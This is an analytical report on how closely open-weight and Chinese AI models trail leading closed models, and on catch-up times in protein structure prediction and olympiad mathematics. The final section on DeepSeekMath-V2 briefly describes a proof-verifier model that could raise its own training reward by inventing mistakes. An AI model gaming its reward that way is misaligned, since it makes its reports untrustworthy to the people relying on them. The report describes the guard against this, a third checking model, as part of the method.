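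The evidence for a small, stable group of leading developers is that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set any of the 18 records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Google led twice, for barely three weeks each time. Companies as rich as Meta have tried for more than three years without setting a record. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held the first four places on GDPx. The leading model has changed far more often than the set of developers that produce leading models, and matching an old record within three months has not been enough to join that set.

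The places just behind the leaders have been much less stable. Meta was second in August 2024, xAI in August 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026. Google was third in 2025 and nearly eight points behind the leader a year later. SemiAnalysis predicted the demise of Gemini in a 2026 newsletter. By November, Kan and colleagues had admitted that this was wrong, though they still considered Google decisively behind OpenAI and Anthropic in almost every field they tested.

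## Open-weight models and how far they trail

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-4 has been closed. Open-weight models reach the same scores later. Estimates of the delay in 2026 range from about three to ten months, largely because analysts use different tests and rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. It writes out many intermediate steps, often tries more than one approach, and then gives a short answer. OpenAI said it had used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, and that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. The company didn't publish the method in detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive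 reasons.

DeepSeek's paper on R1, which came out with the weights in January 2025, described a method that worked. DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. V3 wrote a group of attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, and a simple program checked the answers and gave each attempt a reward. Training then made an attempt more or less likely to recur according to its *advantage*:

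advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt out of four is right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four attempts are right, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well an attempt was going. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary, which saves a lot of computing.

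DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning without showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew longer, although nobody had asked for that. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and had the improved model write about 600,000 samples of reasoning. It then added 200,000 samples of other kinds, fine-tuned V3 on all of them, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

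The paper also listed two approaches that had failed, including a tree search like AlphaGo's. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so nobody could repeat the work exactly. But other developers now knew that a fairly simple training method was enough.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to train smaller models. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. The same model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The small model thus gained much more from a stronger model's outputs than from the kind of training the stronger model had received, which is one reason leading developers try to prevent distillation.

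### When R1 caught up

R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, while OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, slightly below o1-preview's 73.3%. The date when R1 caught up with o1-preview therefore depends on how an analyst combines the two results.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long the open-weight model R1 trailed the first proprietary model to match its overall score, and got 130 days. A second method sets a threshold at every 5% on a benchmark and measures the time between a proprietary model crossing it and an open model doing so. For the thresholds that o1-preview crossed first and R1 crossed next, this gives 4.3 months, which is the same as 130 days.

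The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated a lag of 8.5 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages scores on a set of tests typical of the period, each scaled so that the period's best model scored 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1 on this average. DeepSeek closed the gap with an improved R1, released on 28 May 2025, 258 days after o1-preview. All three calculations start on the same day, so they differ only in which version of R1 they count as level with o1.

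Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time of the era before. In the first era, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI had offered it to developers. In the second, an open model caught up with o1 after 8.5 months. In the third, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Counting the original R1 as the model that caught up in the second era would make the sequence 17, 4.3 and then 4.8 or 6 months. Three eras are too few to establish a halving, especially when the result depends on which models are compared.

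### Four months and eight points

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for January to May 2026, four months, is slightly longer than its October 2025 estimate of about three months (3.5 before rounding) for the period since January 2023. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The two estimates also use different averages. Epoch AI's first estimate averages over ECI scores, measuring how much later open models reached each one. Its second averages the lag over days, so a long wait between open releases counts for more. The lag also varied widely during the earlier period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. The evidence that open models fell further behind between the two estimates is therefore weak.

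The average gap in 2026 was eight ECI points. At 15 points a year, roughly the frontier's recent pace, eight points correspond to

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months,

or 6.9 months at 14 points a year. Both are well above the measured lag of four months. Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for a draw, under which an open model can be a few points behind and still count as level. With the stricter rule Epoch AI got six months, close to what the points suggest.

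The measured lag depends heavily on whether near-equal scores count as level. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the strict lag on 28 May 2026 was 6.3 months. But GPT-5.2 Pro, which led until 5 February, scored only 2.6 points more than K2.6, which is about the size of the margins of error. If the two count as level, the lag falls to 3.7 months.

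Even with a strict rule, a gap in points would not convert exactly into a gap in months. The frontier jumps when a company releases a model and then stays flat, so the time since it was at a given score depends on release dates as well as the average pace.

### Counting from release day

Raschka measures each open model's lag on the day its weights came out. He uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models of different ages. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index is estimated with *item response theory*, the same kind of method Epoch AI uses for the ECI.

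| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Its score stays the same afterwards, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. On that date, Ergo was two days old and had the score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

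Raschka counts each lag from the first day a closed model reached the score, while Epoch AI counts from the last, so his lags are longer whenever one model leads for a long time. He also leaves out unreleased systems and notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (June 2026), applied nearly the same rule to the main Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Only 23 of 324 open models had beaten every earlier open model. The latest of these, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

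### Public and private tests

Open models trail furthest on private benchmarks, whose questions the organisers keep secret. The threshold method, applied in 2026 to nine public and eight private benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. By this measure, the gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

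The method works best when every benchmark has scores for every important model. Few do, so the analysts dropped a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, which left about 110 measurements. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The analysts sometimes overruled it, always to include a measurement it had rejected.

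An open model can cross several thresholds at once, and the gaps measured at the lower ones are longer than the lag at the top of the scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in a test by a US government institute. If that result had been official, the model would have closed a gap of about five months to the best models of November 2025 and one of more than nine months to Grok 4, from July 2025, which no open model had yet matched on that benchmark. The average would have included both gaps, whereas Raschka would have counted only the five-month one.

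Luck also adds to the lag. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to do slightly better than usual, and closed models have more chances to do this because benchmarks tend to test more of them than open ones. These problems affect both public and private tests, so they don't by themselves explain the difference between the two.

Open models may do relatively well on public benchmarks because their developers trained them on very similar tasks, or accidentally included the test questions in training text from the internet. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its estimate may understate the gap as a result.

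But the way organisers run private tests could also lower the scores of open models. To keep their questions secret, some organisers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the same weights and promise not to store data. Mistakes in the hosting software can make a model perform slightly worse and are hard to detect.

A few of the private benchmarks may favour closed models. OpenAI had access to many of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and ARC Prize sends its hidden puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services. The private benchmarks also include all three in the reasoning category, so a weakness at reasoning would look the same as a weakness on secret questions.

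Writing new questions as similar as possible to those in a public test would help separate these explanations. If open models' scores fell more on the new questions than closed models' did, training on the test would be the likely cause. Running a public test through the same outside hosts would show how much of the difference comes from hosting.

### Is the gap growing?

| Measurement | Models or period | Lag in months |
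|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Thresholds, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Thresholds, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, four tests of AI agents | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2, at release | 3.4 |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |

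The threshold count shows a growing gap, while yaroslavvb's chart shows a shrinking one. Much of the disagreement comes from where the trend starts. DeepSeek V3, which has the widest gap on yaroslavvb's chart, came out less than four weeks before R1, which has nearly the narrowest gap in the threshold count. Moving the start of the trend line from December 2024 to January 2025 can easily change its slope from downward to upward.

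Together, the general measures put open-weight models about three to six months behind in 2026, with no clear trend since early 2025. The lag is probably longer on private tests, though nobody has established how much of the extra delay reflects ability.

Even models with equal scores may not be equally useful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic had built better tools around its model and because developers can train for public benchmarks. They also argue that, unlike Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, R1 was hardly used for commercially valuable work.

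### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a revised index

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights in early November. The Belarusian site kv.by reported in *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Before that, the best open model had been 12 points behind.

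A few days later Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, and K3.1 Pro fell to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap was 12 points again, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Open-weight models were therefore 12 points behind if K3.1 Pro counted as one, and 26 points behind if it did not.

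By late November, K3.1 Pro had 47 points and a new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 in about a month. Nine of the 15 added points came from the change of tests, and the other six came later, mainly because Anthropic had released a better model.

Earlier revisions had also widened the gap. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. By June, after a revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) had them at 55 and 43, doubling the gap to 12 points. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. That gap grew to six points when the index changed again in September, according to a notice archived by the newsletter The Code.

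Part of the reason is that organisers replace tests once the best models do too well on them, and the leaders' scores spread out again on the harder tests. Scores from different versions of a test therefore can't show whether rivals are catching up, so Raschka keeps them separate in his catalogue of models.

Another explanation, from IT之家, is that version 5 removed the advantage of models that had practised on public questions, because private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of its weight. The individual results support this only in part. K3.1 Pro did especially badly on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 37% to Opus 5.5's 68%. With a weight of 10%, that test accounts for about three of the 12 points. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond as a test that is not private.

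The difficulty of the questions may matter more in that case. K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by nine points on the full exam and by about 21 on the Diamond version, according to Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In the same results, it leads by four points on AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks with a private question set. K3.1 Pro's weakness seems to depend on the kind of task at least as much as on whether the questions are secret.

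Results from real use fall between these extremes. Agent Arena rates models by signs of success or failure in people's own tasks, such as complaints, corrections and commands that produce errors. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall, the highest of any open-weight model.

Most people can't run K3.1 Pro, even though they can download it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than a home computer can handle. The public weights also differ slightly from the model Moonshot offered in October, because the company removed training material on cyberattacks from the open version.

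### The gap between China and the United States

K3.1 Pro was both the strongest Chinese model and the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, so by Raschka's measure the United States was 93 days ahead of China on 3 December. Among open-weight models, China was 84 days ahead, the difference between the lags of K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

Since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, the threshold method has given almost the same results for Chinese open models as for all open models. Before that, the Chinese models were clearly further behind. The open-weight lag has since been a reasonable guide to China's lag, but only because leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Alibaba, however, has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. According to Inc. Russia, the Chinese government required companies to register exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, from 16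 October 2026. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. If other companies stop publishing their weights, open-weight models could fall further behind without China doing so.

### Chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have got around this partly by renting computers in other Asian countries. The US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The article cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI postponed releases because it had less access to chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Spare capacity would be expected if Chinese customers had lost access. But the Zhipu report is an allegation about one company, and a postponed release affects how far open models trail only if the postponed model would have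 beaten the best open one.

Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, but on paper the coming Ascend 950DT performs about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations a second as Nvidia's Rubin R200 and has about a fifth of its memory bandwidth. Huawei would have to supply many more chips to make up the difference.

A shortage of computing hasn't prevented Chinese developers from following closely so far. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 needed much less computing. Distillation and better algorithms could each explain part of the difference,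 but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 samples, so millions of exchanges could make a difference to a model. Inc. Russia reports that after Kimi K3 came out in July, the White House accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of an Anthropic model and of using banned Nvidia chips.

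Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in V3's training data included text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it. This makes DeepSeek's denial credible for R1's reasoning method, but it doesn't show how other companies trained later models.

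Developers of closed models have since made distillation harder. Many hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling with such restrictions. This evidence is second-hand, and it does not compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them.

Tom's Hardware estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months. It starts from an estimate of three to six months that Mozilla published in September and assumes that the defences will slow Chinese developers further, but it gives no calculation for the increase. It also cites Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months as a general gap in ability, although Epoch AI measured it only on computer security. Nine months is possible, and close to the lag already seen on the private benchmarks, but the forecast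 is little more than a guess.

The scores don't yet show a slowdown. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more reinforcement learning, and announced it in the same month that Anthropic described its new defences. If the latest restrictions on chips and distillation have a large effect, it should appear first in models that Chinese developers train from scratch in 2027.

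## Specialised systems in protein structure and mathematics

The models in Epoch AI's ranking all do roughly the same work, but in science a general model may also compete with a system built for a single task. Google DeepMind has led two fields with such systems. AlphaFold 2 became the best predictor of protein structures in 2020, and the closest rivals to its successor are still other specialised systems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within a point of a gold medal in olympiad mathematics in 2024, but general models outperformed them a year later.

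### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure it with X-rays or magnetic resonance, but this is slow, and according to *HelixFold* (2022) they had determined only about a hundred thousand structures. A structure predictor uses the order of the amino acids to calculate where the atoms should be.

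*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's paper, describes two older approaches. One simulated the physical forces within the protein, which took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. The other used evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes too. A program can line up versions of the same protein from many species, find pairs of positions that tend to change together, and guess that they touch. *Starting at Go* explains that this approach took over from its predecessors as DNA data grew rapidly in the early 2000s.

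Researchers compare their programs every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and entrants typically have three weeks to return their predictions. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most of these targets are harder to predict than a recent structure picked at random from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive.

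The main score is

GDT_TS = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4

where *P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their real position, *P*<sub>2</sub> the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 60% of its amino acids within one ångström, 80% within two, 95% within four and all of them within eight scores about 84.

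At CASP14, whose results came out on 30 November 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved an average score of 88 on 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Its typical error in a protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. In the overall ranking, which adds up how far each group's predictions beat the average, AlphaFold 2 scored 244, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second with 91.

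AlphaFold 2 used the same evolutionary clues as earlier programs but was far better at inferring structure from them. Its network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and a second covering every pair of positions in the protein. It repeatedly updates each table with information from the other, converts the result into atomic positions, and feeds this prediction back into the network to refine it.

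### AlphaFold 2's followers

Baker's laboratory began work on a rival system with little information beyond DeepMind's conference presentation. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) presented RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the CASP result. DeepMind published its own paper and code the same day.

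*Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* describes RoseTTAFold as a modification of AlphaFold 2's code, but that code was not public while Baker's laboratory was building its system. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, RoseTTAFold was inspired by AlphaFold but had a new architecture, which fits the dates better. RoseTTAFold processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and their positions in space all at once, and passes information between the three.

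Reviews disagree about RoseTTAFold's accuracy. *Comprehensive assessment of protein loop modeling programs on large-scale datasets* calls it comparable to AlphaFold 2's at CASP14, while *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* says AlphaFold 2 was more accurate. RoseTTAFold's developers claimed only to approach AlphaFold 2, so it is best counted as coming close without matching it. *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases* notes that RoseTTAFold was relatively fast and needed relatively little computing power. It could also predict how several proteins fit together, which DeepMind had not trained AlphaFold 2 to do. DeepMind responded within months with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for that purpose.

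An equally accurate copy took longer. DeepMind had released a detailed description of AlphaFold 2, the code for running it and its weights. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* points out that DeepMind did not release the training code or the prepared training data. The OpenFold project, led from Columbia University, wrote its own training code and released trained weights in June 2022, almost 19 months after CASP14 and 11 months after DeepMind's paper.

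Preparing the data was a large part of the work. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, aligning related sequences on the scale that training requires takes millions of processor hours. OpenFold's developers published their five million alignments so that others would not have to repeat the computation.

*OpenProteinSet*, which describes the data, also reports a training run on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The resulting model, OpenFold, averaged 73.8 on 90 targets from CASP15, the 2022 contest, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. The margin of error was about five points either way, and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the targets. That is close enough for a replication by Cottier's standard, but OpenFold was also partly a distillation of AlphaFold 2. Its developers used AlphaFold 2's weights to predict 270,000 structures for their training set, because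 training a separate model for this would have cost too much.

Meta's ESMFold, from July 2022, gave up some accuracy for speed. It doesn't use the aligned sequences and relies instead on a language model trained on millions of proteins rather than text. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* reports that this made predictions for short sequences almost 60 times faster. Meta used it to predict 617 million structures, mostly of proteins from microbes that nobody had studied individually. On the CASP14 targets, ESMFold averaged about 0.68 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. Helixon's OmegaFold also didn't use alignments and was generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

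Some users switched from AlphaFold 2 to ESMFold for certain jobs, although ESMFold did not match it. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a 2024 review, still recommended AlphaFold 2 for individual proteins and suggested language models for very large collections or for proteins without known relatives.

DeepMind did not enter CASP15, where most of the best groups built on AlphaFold 2. Several improved on its predictions, but they used its design and usually its weights, so their results do not show that they could have built such a system themselves.

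### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented DeepMind's next system on 8 May 2024. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs (*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*). It starts with randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement, much as an image generator turns random noise into a picture.

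This time DeepMind published a description of AlphaFold 3 but no code. Researchers could use the system only through a website, where DeepMind limited the number of predictions and did not allow commercial use. The limit was 30 a day by 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

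Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) calls this open-sourcing, but the licence ruled out commercial use and researchers had to apply for the weights. By then, other developers had released similar systems.

| System | Developer | Public release | Time since AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
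| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 months |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US startup | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Protenix | ByteDance | by November 2024 | 6 months |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | 6 months |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | almost 18 months |

The followers relied heavily on DeepMind's paper, which set out the algorithms step by step, and on the public archive of protein structures. Baidu also had experience from HelixFold, its version of AlphaFold 2. ByteDance described Protenix as a full reproduction of AlphaFold 3, though its team had to correct some mistakes and settle ambiguities in the published description. Chai Discovery added information from a protein language model, so Chai-1 copied AlphaFold 3 less closely.

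Baidu claimed that HelixFold3 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 for common kinds of molecule. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 correctly placed 77% of the small molecules in a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's developers also claimed comparable accuracy, and they let companies use the model and published the training code. OpenFold3's developers said their preview did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

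FoldBench, a 2025 comparison run by people who had built none of the systems, tested AlphaFold 3 against HelixFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on recently published structures. AlphaFold 3 had the highest accuracy on most tasks, but each of the five systems got more than half of the pairings between antibodies and their targets wrong.

The catch-up time therefore depends on whose test is used. It was about four months on the developers' own tests, but 20 months or more on FoldBench, counting to the first system that did clearly better than AlphaFold 3. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported at the end of 2025 that ByteDance's new model beat AlphaFold 3 on most of FoldBench's protein tasks. This was also a developer's claim, but others had designed the test.

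### Did withholding the code help?

Rivals took almost 19 months to match AlphaFold 2, whose code DeepMind had released after seven and a half months. They took either four months or about 20, depending on the measure, to match AlphaFold 3, whose code DeepMind withheld for six months. The delay was not clearly longer for AlphaFold 3 by either measure, as it should have been if withholding code protected a lead for long. HelixFold3 and Chai-1 came out before the AlphaFold 3 code, and Boltz-1 came out within a week of it, too soon for the code to have made much difference.

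This is a weak test because followers in 2024 already had AlphaFold 2's code, OpenFold's training software and millions of ready-made alignments. More companies also wanted to design drugs with AI by then. If DeepMind had released everything in May 2024, a rival might have appeared even sooner.

Withholding AlphaFold 3's code may also have encouraged rivals. Anyone could download AlphaFold 2 from July 2021, and DeepMind allowed commercial use of its weights from early 2022, so most users did not need a replacement. Drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3, so Chai Discovery and Boltz-1's developers could offer them a usable model when DeepMind would not, much as Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B when OpenAI withheld GPT-3's.

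Access to a detailed paper seems to have mattered more than access to the code. Every follower in the table started from DeepMind's description, and the public archive supplied most of the data. It is unknown how much longer DeepMind's lead would have lasted if it had withheld the method as well as the code.

### Protein structure in 2026

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its in-house system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind unfamiliar drug-like molecules. The company published its results but not the method or the model. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so they can't compare it fairly with their own systems or check how much the choice of tests favoured it.

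Public systems have kept improving. ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in early 2026 and said that it outperformed AlphaFold 3 while using the same cutoff date for training data. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. Apple released SimpleFold, which has a simpler architecture and needs no alignments, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) cites another open project, OpenDDE, from Aureka Research.

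Public systems have thus probably caught up with AlphaFold 3 on many tasks, but if the results from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic hold up, its unreleased system is well ahead of them. Private data could widen the gap, because drug companies hold many structures that they never publish. Some of those companies have begun to train versions of OpenFold3 on these structures without sharing the data with each other, so Isomorphic is not the only developer that can benefit.

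### A silver medal with formal proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8% receive gold medals.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for the 2024 contest, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof's network proposed steps, and Lean either rejected each one or showed what remained to be proved. A tree search like AlphaZero's chose which steps to explore. The network then trained on each completed proof. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the hardest problems, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs that succeeded.

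AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point or line, and a conventional program works out everything that follows. If the statement to be proved isn't among the results, the language model tries a different addition.

Together the two systems earned full marks on four of the six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. One of the four was the hardest in the contest, which only five students fully solved. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

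### Gold medals for general models

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score two days later for a version of Gemini called Deep Think. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both finished within the students' time limit. The programmer Simon Willison found the result much more impressive than the silver medal for these reasons, and because a single model had done it.

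The two-day delay means very little, because both companies took the same exam in the same week and the dates of their announcements depended on publicity rules. The organisers had asked cooperating companies to wait until 28 July but then let them publish on the 21st, according to GDN Online. OpenAI had not formally entered. As with DeepStack and Libratus, two long projects happened to finish at about the same time.

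The catch-up time from AlphaProof's silver medal to OpenAI's gold was just under a year, but the contest is annual, so the measured time could hardly have been shorter. A general model might have reached silver-medal level months earlier, when there was no new olympiad to test it on.

Google's result had better confirmation than OpenAI's. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's 35 points, while OpenAI did not have its entry officially marked and relied on three former medallists. Himalaya Times (2025) adds Dolinar's caution that the organisers could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. Even the official marking was less formal than the marking of students' scripts, which involves confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the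 people who mark the contest recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be assessed on the spot.

The higher medal also exaggerates the difference in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were of a kind that the best models could already handle. The sixth was much harder, and neither company's model solved it. The general models were clearly faster and easier to use than AlphaProof, but AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of 2024, so it was unclear whether they were better at the most difficult mathematics.

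Models that the public could use in July 2025 did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests, found that those it tried scored below 40%. But outside researchers soon got gold-level results from publicly available models by having them check and revise their own proofs many times. Part of the companies' lead therefore came from how they used their models and how much computing they spent on each answer. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once. Noam Brown, who co-developed Libratus before moving to OpenAI, said that this was expensive but did not give the cost.

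### DeepSeek and Nvidia publish the method

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, with weights that anyone could download, on 27 November 2025. This was 131 days after OpenAI announced that its model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek reported that its model also solved five. This was weaker evidence than a result from the contest itself, because DeepSeek arranged its own marking and the problems had been public for four months.

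DeepSeekMath-V2 uses trained models instead of Lean to check proofs. One model writes a proof, and a second, the verifier, looks for mistakes and scores it. Because the verifier could raise its own training reward by inventing mistakes, a third model checks whether the mistakes it reports are real. The proofs don't have to be translated into a formal language, but the models checking them can be wrong, whereas Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

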